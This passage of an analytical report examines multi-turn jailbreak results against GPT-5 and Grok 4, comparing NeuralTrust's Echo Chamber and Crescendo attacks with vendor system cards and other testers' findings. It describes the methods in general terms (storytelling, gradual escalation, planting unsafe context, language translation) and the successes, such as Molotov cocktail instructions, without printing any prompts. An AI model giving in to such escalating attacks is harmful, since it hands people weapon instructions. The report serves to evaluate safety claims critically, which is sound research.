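According to Chouldechova and colleagues, attack success rates can be compared only if they measure the same kind of thing and measure it accurately. One published comparison, between a method's 89% and a rival's 31%, failed the first condition. The 89% was calculated by counting a request as answered if at least one of 392 responses succeeded, while the 31% was based on one response per request.

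The second condition can matter even more. Nguyen and colleagues tested a jailbreak that translates requests into less common languages. It scored 96.0% when a program counted every response without a refusal phrase as a success, and 2.7% when an LLM judged whether the answers were specific and convincing. Of 50 final responses the team examined from one model, 31 had only translated the request back into English.

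The choice of judge and budget can reverse a ranking. In tests on GPT-5 by Zhang and colleagues, Chain of Attack had a success rate of 81.1% and Crescendo 24.1% when each method used its own judge and a generous budget. When both had a smaller budget and an attack counted as a success only if three judges agreed, Crescendo led by 18.3% to 11.3%.

Success rates can also vary between versions of one attack, and *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that a single rate is incomplete without the spread across versions. Alobaid used two versions in June 2025 but gave one combined figure for each category.

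Results for Gemini 2.5 Flash differ widely. Kumarappan and Mujoo called it "nearly immune", with an average success rate of 0.1% for their conversations. In the January paper, it was the most vulnerable of the seven models, and Echo Chamber succeeded in 8 of 11 runs. Both results may well be right. Kumarappan and Mujoo used scripts fixed in advance, while Echo Chamber adapts to each reply, and a model that resists fixed scripts can easily be vulnerable to an adaptive attack.

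## What the developers and other testers found around release

OpenAI published safety results for GPT-5 on launch day, and xAI published its results for Grok 4 six weeks after launch. Neither company gave a separate success rate for multi-turn jailbreaks, so no figure in either document conflicts with NeuralTrust's reports. Outside testers also found both models vulnerable, sometimes to simpler attacks than NeuralTrust's.

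### Safe-completions

OpenAI had changed its safety training for GPT-5. Earlier models, such as the reasoning model o3, learned to either comply fully or refuse, depending on the request. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* explains that this works badly for dual-use requests, which could come from someone harmless or someone dangerous. A model that assumes the user is harmless will answer in full. When OpenAI asked for the electrical details of setting off a firework, o3 did the calculations, while GPT-5 declined to give figures and pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data.

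Safe-completion training rewards a model based on what it writes, rather than how well it judges the user. It penalizes responses that break OpenAI's policies, with larger penalties for worse violations, and rewards responses within the policies for being helpful. A refusal can still be helpful if it explains why and offers a safer alternative.

In principle, the new training should help against storytelling attacks. A story can disguise what the user wants, but weapon instructions are just as dangerous when a fictional character recites them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), one reason for the change was that the earlier training was brittle when users disguised their intent. NeuralTrust's Molotov result was therefore a failure on the kind of request the new training was supposed to handle better. But OpenAI had claimed only that failures would be rarer and milder, and one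 successful attack is not enough to tell whether they were.

### Which GPT-5 did NeuralTrust attack?

GPT-5 in ChatGPT is a system of several models, with a router that chooses between them. A fast model, which OpenAI calls gpt-5-main in the system card, answers most questions. A slower one, gpt-5-thinking, reasons before it answers. NeuralTrust attacked gpt-5-chat. This is almost certainly gpt-5-main under another name, since OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* describes gpt-5-chat-latest as the non-reasoning model from ChatGPT.

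The distinction matters because gpt-5-main was much easier to jailbreak. OpenAI tested the models with StrongReject, an academic test that inserts known jailbreaks into requests a model should refuse. LLM graders judged whether each response was safe.

| Type of request | gpt-5-main | GPT-4o | gpt-5-thinking | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 0.934 | 0.937 | 0.995 | 0.985 |
| Violence | 0.948 | 0.955 | 0.999 | 0.992 |
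| Abuse, disinformation and hate | 0.978 | 0.981 | 0.999 | 0.995 |
| Sexual content | 0.967 | 0.961 | 0.995 | 0.991 |

The numbers are the share of responses that stayed safe. On violence, the fast model, gpt-5-main, failed in 5.2% of cases and gpt-5-thinking in about 0.1%. The fast model also did slightly worse than its predecessor, GPT-4o, in three of the four categories. OpenAI described this result as "close to parity".

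Repeating NeuralTrust's test exactly is probably no longer possible. OpenAI's later results are for versions of the chat model from 15 August and 3 October 2025, both newer than the one NeuralTrust attacked. OpenAI's developer reference page, *GPT-5 Chat*, now marks gpt-5-chat-latest as deprecated.

### Does the result contradict OpenAI's system card?

StrongReject uses known jailbreaks, so it can't measure how a model responds to an attacker who adapts to its replies. OpenAI also tested longer conversations, in a set it calls Production Benchmarks, but modelled them on ordinary ChatGPT use rather than on jailbreaks. In these tests, gpt-5-main gave unsafe responses about violent and non-violent crime significantly less often than GPT-4o, which OpenAI attributed to safe-completions.

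OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) explains that these conversations are typically very long and contain bad replies from earlier models. The tested model therefore starts with unsafe material already in its context, as Echo Chamber tries to arrange. But OpenAI fixes the messages in advance, and there is good reason not to treat such a test as evidence about adaptive attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted one team's fixed scripts almost completely, yet Echo Chamber often succeeded against it.

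OpenAI also hired more than 400 external testers, who spent over 5,000 hours attacking GPT-5, according to the company. (CyberScoop's *Guess what else GPT-5 is bad at?* (2025) quoted the system card as giving 9,000 hours, so OpenAI seems to have corrected the figure.) But OpenAI aimed this work at gpt-5-thinking. In one campaign, 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence and law enforcement tried to get help planning violent attacks, including help with weapons. They compared the replies of gpt-5-thinking and o3 without knowing which was which, and rated gpt-5-thinking safer 65.1% of the time. That is a clear improvement, but it doesn't show how often either model gave dangerous help.

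Microsoft's red team also attacked gpt-5-thinking, with more than 70 experts working by hand and automated tools running almost a million hostile conversations. The team found the model highly resistant to generic single-message jailbreaks, but wrote in the system card that tailored multi-turn attacks "may occasionally succeed". It added that such attacks took a lot of effort and usually produced only moderately harmful material.

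NeuralTrust's attack illustrates that warning more than it contradicts it. It was a tailored multi-turn attack that succeeded at least once, against a model that was weaker, by OpenAI's own figures, than the one Microsoft tested. NeuralTrust's success within about a day casts more doubt on the claim about effort, but NeuralTrust had developed its method in advance, and Microsoft made no such claim about gpt-5-main.

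CyberScoop reported that Sarah Bird, Microsoft's chief product officer for responsible AI, said the red team's tests had put "GPT-5" among the safest models OpenAI had made. ChatGPT users would reasonably have taken "GPT-5" to include the fast model that answers most of their questions, but the red-team results in the system card are for gpt-5-thinking.

### Why a Molotov cocktail is a weak test of the biological safeguards

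As a precaution, OpenAI treated gpt-5-thinking as highly capable in biology and chemistry and added safeguards that don't apply to ordinary forbidden requests. A fast classifier checks whether the content concerns biology. If it does, a second model judges whether the response is too dangerous to show. The checks run on every turn and cover the user's messages and the final output. OpenAI can also ban users, and in extreme cases report them to the police.

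Testers got past parts of this system. On a platform run by the security company Gray Swan, they made 28,367 attempts to get help with biological weapons and submitted 277 successful jailbreaks, a success rate of 0.98%. OpenAI reviewed 60 examples and found that its monitor would have blocked 58 and that the other two were grading errors. The UK government's AI Security Institute found one jailbreak that evaded every layer. OpenAI was still patching it when the card was published, and argued that anyone developing such an attack would have triggered enough warnings to get banned.

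A conversation about petrol bombs would be unlikely to trigger a biology classifier. OpenAI also describes its biology checks as running on gpt-5-thinking and its smaller version, and doesn't mention gpt-5-main. NeuralTrust's result is therefore almost no evidence about whether GPT-5 would have helped someone make a biological weapon.

The risks that OpenAI accepted include the weakness that Crescendo exploits. Users might ask for gradually more detailed biological information, or combine harmless pieces from several sessions. OpenAI considered this risk low because novices in its own trial got little useful help.

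### Grok 4's late model card

xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, as Nolan reported in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (2025), a Fortune article of 17 July. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI had joined other companies in promising to be open about their models' capabilities and risk assessments. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. When NeuralTrust published its success rates, then, there was no official jailbreak figure to compare them with.

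xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card*, dated 20 August 2025, reports that through the API, Grok 4 answered 0% of plain harmful requests, 0% with a jailbreak in the user's message and 1% with a jailbreak in the system prompt. On the web, it answered 0% of plain requests and 1% with a jailbreak. xAI rounded these figures to the nearest percentage point.

xAI obtained these results with a refusal policy in the system prompt, along with a warning about jailbreaks. It reported that both helped a great deal, but the card has no figures without them, so readers can't tell how much of the protection came from a few paragraphs of instructions.

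Those instructions probably weren't there when NeuralTrust attacked the model in July. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, dates them to late August and says the original release had no meaningful guardrails. The post reports that about a week after the card came out, Grok 4 still answered a plain request for instructions to make a nerve agent, though it refused the following week. It also reports that xAI removed the card's reference to testing by the UK AI Security Institute without changing the card's date.

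xAI's near-zero rates and NeuralTrust's rates of 30% to 67% could both be accurate, because the two companies probably tested Grok 4 with different protections. They also tested different attacks. xAI used one set of harmful requests throughout and inserted jailbreaks into them, and its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) confirms that these requests were single-turn.

xAI also admitted in the Grok 4.1 card that its earlier results covered only English prompts, by mistake, although the Grok 4 card had listed six languages. With all six included, the two versions of Grok 4.1 answered 5% and 7% of plain harmful requests. Oddly, they answered only 0% to 2% when xAI added a jailbreak. One likely reason is that the jailbreak figure counts only requests that the model would otherwise have refused. If so, a low figure shows that these particular jailbreaks added little, rather than that the model rarely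 gave harmful answers.

### How far other testers back up NeuralTrust

Several people found Grok 4 easy to jailbreak in July 2025 without a method like Echo Chamber. *xAI's Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails* describes getting harmful answers while avoiding role-play and gradual escalation. SplxAI got instructions for an explosive on its third test run, using a jailbreak that had been public for more than a year.

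SplxAI then ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios against Grok 4 with no system prompt, with a basic one for a finance chatbot, and with one that its software had "hardened" by rewriting it after failed tests. The company, renamed SPLX, published a similar test of GPT-5 in *GPT-5 Under Fire* (2025). Higher scores are better.

| Model | System prompt | Security score | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
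| Grok 4 | None | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Grok 4 | Basic | 90.74 | 98.81 |
| Grok 4 | Hardened | 93.60 | 100.00 |
| GPT-5 | None | 2.26 | 13.57 |
| GPT-5 | Basic | 43.27 | 57.15 |
| GPT-5 | Hardened | 55.40 | 51.57 |

The Grok 4 scores fit xAI's later statement that the system prompt made a big difference. They fit less well with NeuralTrust's account that Grok 4 refused the first, overly direct prompts and that the combined attack failed in 70% of attempts at the toxin. If Grok 4 complied with almost everything when it had no system prompt, an elaborate attack shouldn't have failed so often. The two companies may have counted success differently, or NeuralTrust may have tested a version with more protection than SplxAI's, though that would contradict the statement NeuralTrust added in October 2026 that it used no system prompt. Either way, SplxAI's test supports the claim that Grok 4 was vulnerable,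 but makes it less clear that anyone needed Echo Chamber and Crescendo to show this.

The GPT-5 scores are harder to trust. SPLX used GPT-4o as a comparison in both reports, and GPT-4o's security score without a system prompt rose from 33.78 in July to 81.95 in August. In the August test, it fell to 52.37 when SPLX added a basic protective prompt. SPLX explains neither change. It also claims that hardening brings GPT-5 to "enterprise-grade" safety, but its own table shows that hardening lowered the safety score from 57.15 to 51.57.

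SPLX doesn't identify which GPT-5 model it tested or give separate results for multi-turn attacks, and its scores cover problems such as leaked data as well as harmful content. The scores suggest that developers shouldn't use GPT-5 without a system prompt, but they don't corroborate the Echo Chamber jailbreak specifically. Ante Gojsalic, a co-founder of SPLX, told CyberScoop that OpenAI and Microsoft had probably run tests that were "not industry relevant". OpenAI responded by pointing to StrongReject, which was a weak answer to concerns about new or multi-turn attacks.

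A test by Tenable, another security company, supports NeuralTrust's result much more closely. Within 24 hours of the launch, Tenable independently got GPT-5 to give instructions for making a Molotov cocktail, the same objective NeuralTrust had chosen. It took four questions using a version of Crescendo, a related multi-turn method, and Tenable published screenshots. Like NeuralTrust, Tenable reported one success and did not say how many attempts failed.

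Tenable's result also weakens the case that storytelling was essential, because Tenable got the instructions in a short conversation without storytelling or Echo Chamber. Tenable doesn't name the GPT-5 model it attacked, which may have been different from the one in the Echo Chamber test, so the two results can't show which method works better.

SPLX and Tenable, like NeuralTrust, sell protection against the problems they reported. SPLX ends its report by offering a free scan, and Tenable presents its jailbreak as evidence that companies need its product, Tenable AI Exposure. The three companies' agreement is good evidence that determined people could jailbreak these models, but not of how often a typical attempt would work, because none of them would have had much reason to publicise a failed attack.

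### Which later cards report multi-turn jailbreaks?

xAI kept testing jailbreaks with single messages for a while. The Grok 4.1 card of November 2025 and xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, both describe sets of single-turn jailbreak templates, and the rates for Grok 4.20 were again between 0% and 2%. By then xAI was also using training similar to OpenAI's safe-completions in some domains.

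A different test in the Grok 4.20 card suggests that such low rates are too favorable. xAI used an automated auditing tool that builds detailed scenarios to pressure a model. In chat, Grok 4.20 cooperated with misuse in 14% of the relevant scenarios. xAI ran the same audit on older models and got 33% for Grok 4.1 and 19% for Grok 4, whose own card had reported rates of 0% to 1%. The audit deliberately uses difficult scenarios and may define a violation differently, so the 19% isn't a correction of the earlier rates.

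xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), dated 14 July, includes multi-turn attacks but combines them with single-turn ones. The model complied with 0.73% of harmful requests under attack. A combined rate can hide a serious weakness. If one attack in twenty was multi-turn and those produced all the successes, the multi-turn success rate would be 0.73% × 20, or 14.6%. xAI doesn't give the proportions, so readers can't rule this out.

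A claim that someone had jailbroken Grok 4.5 appeared shortly after its release, supported by a few screenshots from a public tester. Penligent, a security vendor, pointed out that the screenshots don't show the number of attempts, the system instructions or whether the result could be repeated. The claim is plausible given the history of these models, but the evidence for it is even weaker than the evidence in NeuralTrust's launch reports.

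xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, from later in 2026, finally gives long attacks their own figure, 1.0%. The category includes Crescendo, other multi-turn jailbreaks and longer attempts at malicious use. This is a real improvement in reporting, although xAI gives no separate rate for Crescendo and doesn't mention Echo Chamber. It also leaves out how many messages or retries the attacker had, which matters because even a 1% chance adds up over repeated attempts.

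Grok 4.6 did better than Grok 4.5 on one jailbreak test and worse on another. Compliance with xAI's standard set of jailbreaks fell from 0.73% to 0.04%, but compliance on StrongReject rose from 1.5% to 3.9%.

OpenAI still used StrongReject as its jailbreak test in the GPT-5.1 system card of November 2025. It reported that the new chat model did better than its predecessor and that the new reasoning model did about as well as the previous one.
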